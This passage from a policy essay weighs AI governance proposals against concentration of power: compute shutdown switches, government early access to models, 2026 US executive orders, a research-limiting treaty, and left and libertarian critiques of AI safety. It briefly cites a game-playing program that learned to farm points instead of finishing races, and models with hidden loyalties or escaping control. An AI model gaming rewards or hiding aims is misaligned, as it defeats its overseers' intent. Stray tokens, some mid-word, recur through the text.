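Tracking becomes much more powerful when the same mechanism can switch the chip off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would let only authorised people or automated mechanisms operate large clusters above a set threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows for remote deactivation. Whoever controls such a switch could cut off a foreign hospital or a domestic critic as well as an illegal training run. Chinese regulators saw this danger and questioned the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about possible back doors. Location checks do not require an off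 switch, so legislators can permit the checks without the switch. If they want both, they could require several independent bodies to approve each shutdown.

### Releasing dangerous models to a few

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can use their models' hacking abilities, so they choose which banks, hospitals and governments can repair their systems first. In June 2026 Anthropic extended its access programme to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Organisations outside the programme must wait or use weaker tools.

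On 2 June President Trump signed an order that brought the federal government into this process. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft proposed 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. The order directs federal agencies, but developers participate voluntarily, Newsday (2026) reported. The order therefore gives officials no legal power to demand a model or block its release, though a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to decline.

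The case for early access is good. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operators should repair them before criminals get the model. But an intelligence agency can use the same model to find ways into other people's computers. An agency that finds a flaw has to choose whether to report it so that the maker can repair it or keep it for spying. The US National Security Agency kept one in Microsoft Windows for years. After hackers leaked the tool that exploited it, criminals used the flaw in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

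On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework that puts the June order into practice. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to models. This complaint is much stronger than the one against reporting thresholds, because citizens cannot tell what officials are allowed to do with the models during those 30 days.

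A government could publish the rules and the criteria for choosing partners without revealing anything useful to hackers. It could also require agencies to report the flaws they find within a fixed time, and make each restriction expire on a set date unless someone justifies it again. Giving courts, news organisations and opposition parties early access would also help, since a government that misused its advantage would have reason to target them.

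### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It adds almost nothing to the government's legal powers, but it also gives the public no way to hold the companies to their promises.

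On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. The order uses Congress's existing definition of AI until officials write a new one, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a post on the blog The White Rabbit Report. Under that definition, "Super Intelligence" covers ordinary software as well as frontier models.

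Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

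The Force coordinates the federal government's work, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Trump did not announce any powers for it to license models, inspect data centres or fine companies, and a president cannot create such powers just by forming a task force. But its members already have considerable powers in their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can demand a company's documents and take it to court.

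The Justice Department followed with its own task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the 13 October memorandum behind it. The task force will organise criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommend which to prioritise and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The memorandum creates no new crimes, but it makes it easier for a few political appointees to learn about a case early, and they could use that knowledge to protect a friendly company or pursue a hostile one.

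The task force also takes over the work of an earlier unit that, according to The White Rabbit Report, the department set up to challenge state AI laws. If the task force succeeds in court, states will lose some of their ability to check both the companies and Washington. Power would then be more concentrated, in the sense used here, even though no federal official had gained a new legal power.

Some of the suspicion goes beyond the evidence. One popular social-media account claimed that officials were using "Super Intelligence" to examine the November elections, but the blog The White Rabbit Report points out that the memorandum mentions neither ballots nor voter rolls. A better-founded worry is that intelligence agencies are likely to be major users of AI, and their chief now leads the review of how the government should handle it. He is a defensible choice because he sees the secret evidence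 on foreign hacking, but a civilian agency with a published charter and a duty to report to Congress would be easier to hold to account. The blog, citing Politico, also says the Force's charter requires its report to cover civil liberties.

### A single national AI project

A government could go further and bring frontier AI development into a single state-run project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters hope that one well-guarded project would be harder to steal from than several companies, and that it could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor.

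If the government combined advanced AI development into a single project, the officials who ran it would see everything and could decide what everyone else saw. Rival companies can now expose one another's failures, and staff who object to a decision can leave for a competitor. A single project would remove both checks and would probably classify much of the evidence. It could also give the president exclusive access to the most capable AI.

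The Manhattan Project is a reason for caution. Bostrom notes that many of its scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort, tried and failed to persuade the government to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area before using it on a city. After the war many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence over nuclear policy. Most members of Congress had funded the project without knowing its purpose.

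Private development can also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues expect that if a private company built superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A national project might be better if a legislature could inspect it and several institutions had to approve its main decisions. A national project that answered only to the president would be worse than several competing companies, because no one outside it would have both the knowledge and the means to resist.

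### Treaties that limit research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be the most intrusive of these measures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join over time. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. International inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

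The cluster limit follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses half of an H100's capacity:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Hobbyists could carry on as before, and companies could still own their data centres and run existing models. The treaty provisions described so far mostly involve monitoring expensive machines.

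Better algorithms would upset this arrangement. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

and the same small cluster could train it in nine days. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers, and eventually those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They propose to limit the research instead.

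The treaty would therefore restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. A new agency in each country would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so the monitoring could begin with a small group, although about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions know the basics of AI research.

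Critics have a strong case here. The treaty would let officials punish people for an idea or a lecture, and the body that classifies research could redefine what is forbidden. Information about individual researchers would reach two governments, one of which already pressures people abroad through their relatives. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also point to intelligence-sharing rules as a way to handle confidential information, and such rules can keep material even from oversight bodies. A researcher accused on secret evidence could then struggle to defend herself.

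Scher and colleagues accept that some parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, and that narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. Those precedents show that such powers are feasible, but not that governments have used them well. For example, the US government classified encryption software as a munition until 1996, which slowed the spread of a technology that now protects millions of people from surveillance.

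Some changes would reduce the danger while keeping the treaty. Legislatures could vote on each addition to the list of forbidden research, and courts could review penalties and let the accused see the evidence. Interviews could take place with a lawyer present, and the research ban could expire unless the members renewed it. Even with these changes, the treaty would conflict with a strong right to free inquiry, so the case for it depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, might reluctantly accept the ban, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible would see it as censorship.

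### Does aligned AI strengthen whoever commands it?

Technical safety research seems to avoid these problems, since making a model more reliable gives nobody legal authority. Critics answer that a would-be dictator can't safely replace his soldiers and officials with AI until it is reliable. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, could remove that obstacle.

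There is evidence that safety research makes AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, many of them motivated by safety, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. The method helped hundreds of millions of users, and it would also help a secret police force. Similarly, tests for hidden aims could help an auditor discover that a model is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, but they could also help a dictator find out which of his models would refuse to fire on a crowd.

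However, an aligned model does not have to obey whoever gives it orders. Claude refused some of the Iranian and Chinese operators' requests, even though they were its users, because Anthropic had trained it to. Developers can use the same methods to build a model that obeys anyone or one that refuses to help with illegal surveillance. Who makes that choice is a political question, and a government that trains its own model can choose obedience.

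Stopping alignment research would also be a poor defence against tyranny. Companies would keep working on control because they want dependable products, but the independent researchers who look for hidden loyalties would be gone. An unreliable AI army might turn on its commander, but it might also kill civilians he had not ordered it to harm.

Scher and colleagues accept the critics' central point. They warn that an aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and cite this as a reason to halt development until governments have built institutions to control it. But the halt would need inspectors, research bans and a council led by two governments. Countries would have to give those bodies considerable power before anyone had shown how to limit that power.

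## The class critique of AI safety

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop AI companies from building their most ambitious products. Many critics on the left nevertheless think that fear of superintelligence serves those companies. Their case is a form of Argument B in which the people protecting their own position are owners, investors and managers rather than officials. Critics often run five claims together:

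- Displacement: people who fear a runaway machine are really afraid of capitalism's drive for profit.
- Distraction: talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.
- Patronage: billionaires pay for the field and so decide what it studies.
- Ideology: the field's ideas rank people who may live in the distant future above workers and minorities alive today.
- Technocracy: experts and companies decide matters that the public should decide.

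Each claim needs different evidence. Financial records can show who pays for research, and an experiment can test whether talk of extinction changes what people worry about. But even if all five claims are true, advanced AI could still escape human control, because people can profit from a fear whether or not the danger is real.

### Displacement: fear of machines or fear of profit

In a well-known thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligent AI the single goal of making paperclips but doesn't tell it when to stop, so it turns the whole Earth into paperclips and kills everyone. Safety researchers use the story to show how a badly chosen goal could be fatal. In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) read it as a story about capitalism and argue that the people who tell it have mistaken its subject.

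The argument starts with the example of an oil well, whose workers do not decide how much to pump. Executives decide, but an executive whose company earns less than shareholders expect will lose the job, and a company that stops growing will lose its market to others. So once a tool becomes capital, meaning an asset that has to produce more assets, it seems to have a will of its own. The cultural critic Mark Fisher argued that people can hardly imagine such a drive without somebody behind it.

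Language models add a second illusion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues pointed out that people automatically look for a mind behind fluent text, even when a program produced it. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people combine the two illusions by imagining a mind inside the talking machine and giving it the only limitless goal they have seen machines pursue, profit for the companies that own them. In their view, people telling the paperclip story then blame the machine's intelligence for something its owners would have made it do anyway.

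This account of why the story appeals to people is plausible, but Blix and Glimmer present it as a suspicion, not a finding. A researcher could test it by comparing fear of AI among people in different jobs, or between countries with larger and smaller private sectors.

Even strong evidence of this kind would not show that the fear is mistaken. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. This failure benefited no shareholder, and a public laboratory could have made the same mistake in choosing what to reward.

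In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, Villarreal (2025) attacks the book from the left. He argues that competition does not force capitalists to act as they do, since they can decide together not to invest and often have in recent decades. He also rejects the book's later explanation that professionals fear AI because it threatens to treat them like the workers below them. He says the people who developed the extinction argument some 20 years ago were mostly isolated teenagers on internet forums, and that the book does not take their detailed reasons seriously. He thinks people fear a machine that could do anything for anyone, and cites the nervous comments under videos of agile robots.

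Internet comments are weak evidence, and Villarreal's history describes the movement's beginnings better than its present, when its members advise governments and run companies. His first objection matters more for politics, because if owners could agree to slow down, they are responsible for not doing so, and critics should not excuse them by blaming an impersonal system.

### Capitalism as a cause of the danger

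The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in 2024, also blames the pursuit of profit, but he takes the risk of extinction seriously. An AI that could do any job would be an ideal employee, since it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. The company that built it first would stand to make enormous profits, while everybody would suffer in a catastrophe. Such a system might also become the most valuable thing in existence, and Lovely thinks it could be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange. If he is right, socialists have reason to worry about losing control of AI, and people who worry about extinction have reason to care who owns the companies.

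Governments take such risks too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet in 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. China's government directs part of the country's investment in AI. Lovely answers that governments also have to consider stability and public support, so they should be less willing than companies to take such risks. That seems right in peacetime but doubtful during an arms race. His argument therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that the pursuit of profit speeds up the race but removing the profit motive would not stop it.

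### Distraction: what the experiments found

In May 2023 more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in *The Nation* called this a marketing strategy that drowned out reports of AI systems being used to control workers and expand surveillance. Soon afterwards an editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss "actual risks".

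Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three ran in the United States, and the second also ran in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

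People worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many comparisons they were making, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The reported *p*-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly

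0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.18 to 0.40

The third experiment thus makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely, though it cannot exclude a small one.

Supporters of safety work have sometimes overstated what the experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

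Her caution is justified because the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has heard warnings about AI for years. Participants could also rate every problem highly, but parliamentary committees have limited hearings and foundations have limited money, so attention to one danger can crowd out another even if people care about both. The experiments did not test effects on policy agendas or budgets, which many critics care about most.

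Other evidence suggests that the public is not easily distracted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They want more public pressure for AI governance, so they had no motive to play down a message that worked.

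Governments have a mixed record. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included reporting rules for very large models, but also sections on discrimination, privacy and workers. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. That decision fits the distraction claim better than anything in the surveys. But ministers justified it by citing crime, cyberattacks and weapons, so it shows security concerns displacing work on bias and is weak evidence about the effect of warnings about extinction.

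### Patronage: who pays for safety research

Much of the money for AI safety has come from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Most of the foundation's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic.

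The figure comes from a 2023 forum post and adds up several years of grants, so it understates the present total. Industry spending is far larger all the same. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 2,200 times the foundation's total:

$725 billion ÷ $336 million ≈ 2,200

Even if safety funding from all sources had reached $1 billion a year by then, which is probably a generous assumption, the four companies would be spending 725 times as much.

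Wealthy people also fund the opposite side of the argument. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million to support the industry, according to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The network's reported total is just over $75 million.

These comparisons show that billionaires as a class have not backed AI safety, but they do not refute the patronage claim. A foundation can dominate a small field with sums that would hardly matter to a technology company. In 2021 the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. Cremer later wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over the paper, including disputes about whether it would cost them and their institutions funding from effective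 altruists.

Money can bias both which questions researchers study and what answers they give. The first kind of bias is very likely in AI safety. Müller and Spielkamp complain, for instance, that work on extinction leaves too little alignment funding for the risk that AI will manipulate its users. But the field can neglect manipulation and still be right about loss of control.

The second kind of evidence would be that researchers with other sources of income reach different conclusions. Some do, but many do not. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Few of those researchers depended on Open Philanthropy, so its grants cannot explain most of their answers.

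Müller and Spielkamp also explain why companies might welcome this kind of research. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it destroys humanity, so a company can appear responsible at no cost. This reasoning ignores the restrictions governments might impose in response to the risk, such as a ban on large training runs, which would cost the companies a great deal even if no catastrophe came. The critics have a better case when they accuse leading firms of regulatory capture.

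AlgorithmWatch's paper cites as evidence of political influence an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the foundation had access to an important office, but not that the fellow changed any of the senator's positions. Companies and trade unions seek the same kind of access.

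Some people within AI safety are uneasy about the field's closeness to the industry. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, who compared it to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. The comparison suggests a conflict of interest that a list of grants would not show, since a safety researcher may hope for a job, shares or computing power from the companies whose products she evaluates.

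### Ideology: future people and present ones

Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a family of ideologies inspired the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The acronym covers seven ideologies, including effective altruism, transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings through technology) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics). They trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and say that its prejudices about race, class and disability survive among people building AGI. They also accuse those people of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

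Gebru's other work shows whom she thinks this language leaves out. According to TIME, her institute studies how the technology industry depends on poorly paid, insecure workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labour the industry has reason to hide. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to whole countries, quoting an earlier charge that rich countries focus on future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

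The most direct support for the ideology claim comes from the arithmetic of longtermism. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth if humanity survived. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected number of lives saved is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

That is 100 million lives, 100 times the benefit of a project certain to save a million people now. Almost any present need ranks lower in such a comparison. Müller and Spielkamp object that the method cannot accommodate human rights, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any violation of them.

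However, the case for AI safety does not need future people. If the median estimate in the survey of researchers were correct, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would be

0.05 × 8 × 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁸

or 400 million. (This treats every outcome the researchers had in mind as extinction, which overstates the figure.) A government that cared only about its present citizens would have reason to act on a risk a hundredth of that size. Müller and Spielkamp rightly object that such probabilities are personal opinions about something unprecedented and not frequencies that anyone has observed. That is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

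*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI whether or not they accept longtermism, and someone who finds this implausible will worry more about climate change. Brennan also says that Torres too often treats the seven beliefs as one doctrine, although their adherents disagree sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cost lives. They share assumptions about how much AI will matter but have different political aims.

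Brennan concedes that effective altruists cannot name a principle for when to stop following their arithmetic. They generally reject its extreme conclusions, such as accepting a genocide for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, but they rely on good sense to do so. Critics can reasonably ask why the public should trust the good sense of people nobody elected, especially once those people have influence over a government.

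The historical argument about eugenics is weaker. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed correlation and regression, statistical methods that researchers now use to measure racial discrimination. An idea's origin gives critics a reason to look for inherited prejudice, but they still have to find it in the present work.

### Technocracy: who decides how much risk to accept

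Cremer and Kemp are concerned mainly with how few people define the terms of existential risk research, and less with who funds it. They argue that the field mostly relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which treats missing out on a technologically advanced future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Most people have never been asked whether they want that future. Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study extinction without techno-utopian assumptions, and that more of the public help decide which risks to take.

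In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes a similar complaint about companies. It calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because anyone who accepts that AGI is coming soon will find it hard to oppose a data centre or a tax break. Müller and Spielkamp make the same point about safety research, arguing that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they discuss how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

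This critique describes some company executives well, but not the people who want to stop AI development. The Nation quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who wanted companies to set their own limits because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". In contrast, MIRI drafted a treaty because it thinks governments can prevent superintelligence, and protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 demanded a pause.

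The charge that the field excludes the public has more support, some of it from insiders. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts reported by Transformer, one of the most common criticisms was that their community was too insular. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said in the survey that outsiders struggle to tell whether the community is acting on its stated motives or deliberately pursuing power, since the behaviour is the same in both cases. For years its members preferred to meet officials privately, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. Publicity may have started one anyway, since Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

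The commentator Anton Leicht defends a narrower approach. He told Transformer that a popular movement might adopt a long list of demands and drop extinction risk from it, and that its members might not understand the risk well enough to choose useful policies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI with or without safety researchers and will listen to whichever groups have organised voters.

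Leicht's argument is strongest on technical questions. A public meeting cannot establish how likely a model is to deceive its developers. But expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse, but they have no special authority to decide what chance other people should accept in return for a shorter journey. Separating these questions is harder with AI, because experts disagree so widely about the probability that whoever picks the experts partly makes the decision.

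More democracy might not produce the policies that the class critics want. Transformer described a poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, which supports the critics' priorities. But the article also says that most Americans do not want AI to continue on its present course. If voters controlled the pace of development, they might well choose stronger restrictions than the companies or many safety researchers would.

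### Safety researchers who study power

AI safety researchers do write about political power, though critics sometimes write as if they ignored it. Müller and Spielkamp, for example, say that longtermists pay far less attention to how human-rights violations could weaken democracy and lead to catastrophe than to misaligned AI. Yet they acknowledge in a note that the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the great challenges ahead. Davidson and colleagues count the head of a leading AI company among the possible plotters. Kulveit and colleagues share aFear that a trade unionist would recognise, warning that people will lose political influence when the economy no longer needs their work.

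This work answers the charge that safety researchers never study their patrons' power, but that charge is only part of the class critique. Davidson and colleagues worry about an illegitimate seizure of power. A class critic also objects to the ordinary, legal power that employers already have, such as the power to install software that monitors a warehouse. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to this concern, but they treat the loss of workers' influence as a future effect of AI, while AI Now argues that it has been under way for more than a decade.

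### How often critical researchers mention class

The class critique is also a minority view among academic critics of AI. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren searched a database of academic publications for articles that combined AI with terms such as "feminism", "racism" and "capitalism". They removed irrelevant results by hand and analysed the full text of 300 articles, about 2.6 million words. They then used software to group the articles by vocabulary.

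Discussion of capitalism was concentrated in two groups that contained 95 of the 300 articles. Articles in those groups used words containing "capital" about 23 times on average, compared with six times in the other articles. The other articles used "bias" more than four times as often as those in the two groups, and "fairness" five times as often. In a rougher check of all social-science and humanities papers on AI, only 330 of 49,254 (0.7%) mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords.

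The 0.7% is a very loose estimate, because many of those papers only use AI as a tool to study something else. The count for the word "class" is also unreliable, because in machine learning a class is a category into which a program sorts data. The main pattern is clearer. Articles about gender were spread across the field, while those about class largely formed their own speciality, which is striking because the researchers had searched for articles about capitalism.

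Vocabulary affects which remedies people consider. Villarreal warns that complaints about biased facial recognition will lose their force once engineers remove the bias, and police will have a more accurate tool for controlling everyone. He is criticizing Blix and Glimmer, who he thinks focus too much on errors. His point also connects the class critique to Argument A, since a civil-liberties lawyer would object to unlimited tracking however well the software worked.

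### What the critics want instead

AI Now regards organised labour as the clearest protection against AI companies. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. But the strike worked because the studios needed scripts, and AI may remove that kind of leverage. Workers therefore have most to gain from bargaining early, especially if AI progresses as rapidly as the extinction argument assumes.

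AI Now also wants governments to break up the largest technology companies. After American prosecutors won an antitrust case against Google, they asked a court to make the company sell its Chrome browser. AI Now was encouraged by the request and warned that companies would use AI as an excuse to escape such remedies. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale, partly because AI products had begun to compete with Google's search engine. Antitrust action would make it harder for one company to gain exclusive access to the best systems. But unless the same safety rules applied to every company, it could also put more companies into the race, which Lovely and many safety researchers fear.

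Some critics prefer public ownership, and the essay on the three factions proposes a publicly run AI project. A small version exists in Switzerland, where two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model called Apertus in 2025. A public model gives schools and hospitals an alternative to buying from the largest firms. However, Apertus is much less capable than the leading models, and public ownership of those would carry the same dangers as a single national project.

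Bans on particular uses avoid most of these problems. AI Now calls for "bright-line rules", which forbid the most harmful uses instead of asking companies to assess and manage the risk themselves. For instance, a law against using AI to set wages from workers' personal data would bind both private and public employers, and an inspector could enforce it without judging how intelligent the system was. Such bans would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control, because the developers would no longer be deciding how it was used.

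Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety procedures. This is close to what MIRI wants, although they distrust the movement MIRI belongs to, and it raises the same enforcement problem. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but Brennan doubts that anyone could maintain it without threatening military action. A voluntary commitment would not require such a threat, but it would not bind the companies that Gebru and Torres trust least.

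## The libertarian charge of world government and regulatory capture

The investor Peter Thiel fears AI less than the worldwide enforcement that a moratorium on AI research would need. He thinks warnings of catastrophe will persuade people to accept a world government, which will then stop science. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, also from the technology industry, make the narrower charge that fear of AI helps companies obtain rules that shut out their competitors. Andreessen also says a small elite uses safety training to control models' answers about politics.

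### Thiel's argument without the theology

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, presents his argument as a warning about the Antichrist, the false saviour who rules the world shortly before its end in Christian prophecy. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024, he discussed two novels from around 1900 in which the Antichrist takes over the world. Neither explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel's explanation is that since 1945 people have had weapons terrible enough to make them hand power to anyone who promises "peace and safety". Most of his argument works without the religion:

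1. A world government would have no rivals, and nobody could move abroad to escape it, so nothing would check its power.
2. People would accept such a government only if they were frightened enough.
3. Dangerous technologies frighten people, often with good reason.
4. Stopping everyone in the world from building dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke".
5. Therefore fear of AI could lead people to accept a world government that watches everyone.

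He adds that stopping technology would not even bring safety. Without economic growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and he expects politics to become nastier and more autocratic. He concedes that the new technologies are dangerous but thinks it is "even more dangerous not to do them".

Premise 4 comes from Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, though he did not say anyone should build such a system. Thiel dropped this distinction in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. That is unfair to all three. Yudkowsky comes closest to this description because he wants governments to halt AI research everywhere,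 but AI research is only one part of science.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe give the history behind the argument in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay published in First Things in late 2025. They argue that after scientists invented nuclear weapons, "the world sought the means to end science". Their second First Things essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng, and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. The essay contains no portrait of a technocrat who builds harmonised regulations, although Lichtenberg (2026) describes it that way in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*.

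Thiel ranks a world state above the other dangers on the grounds that hardly anyone worries about it. This is a poor reason, because neglect may be a reason for one more person to study a danger but does not make the danger greater. Bostrom and Caplan had also written about the danger of a world state years earlier.

### From one treaty to a world state

The argument also depends on the premise, which Thiel does not defend, that a body created to control one technology will grow into a general government. A general government can tax people, command police and make laws on any subject. The international bodies that control weapons have existed for decades without gaining any of these powers.

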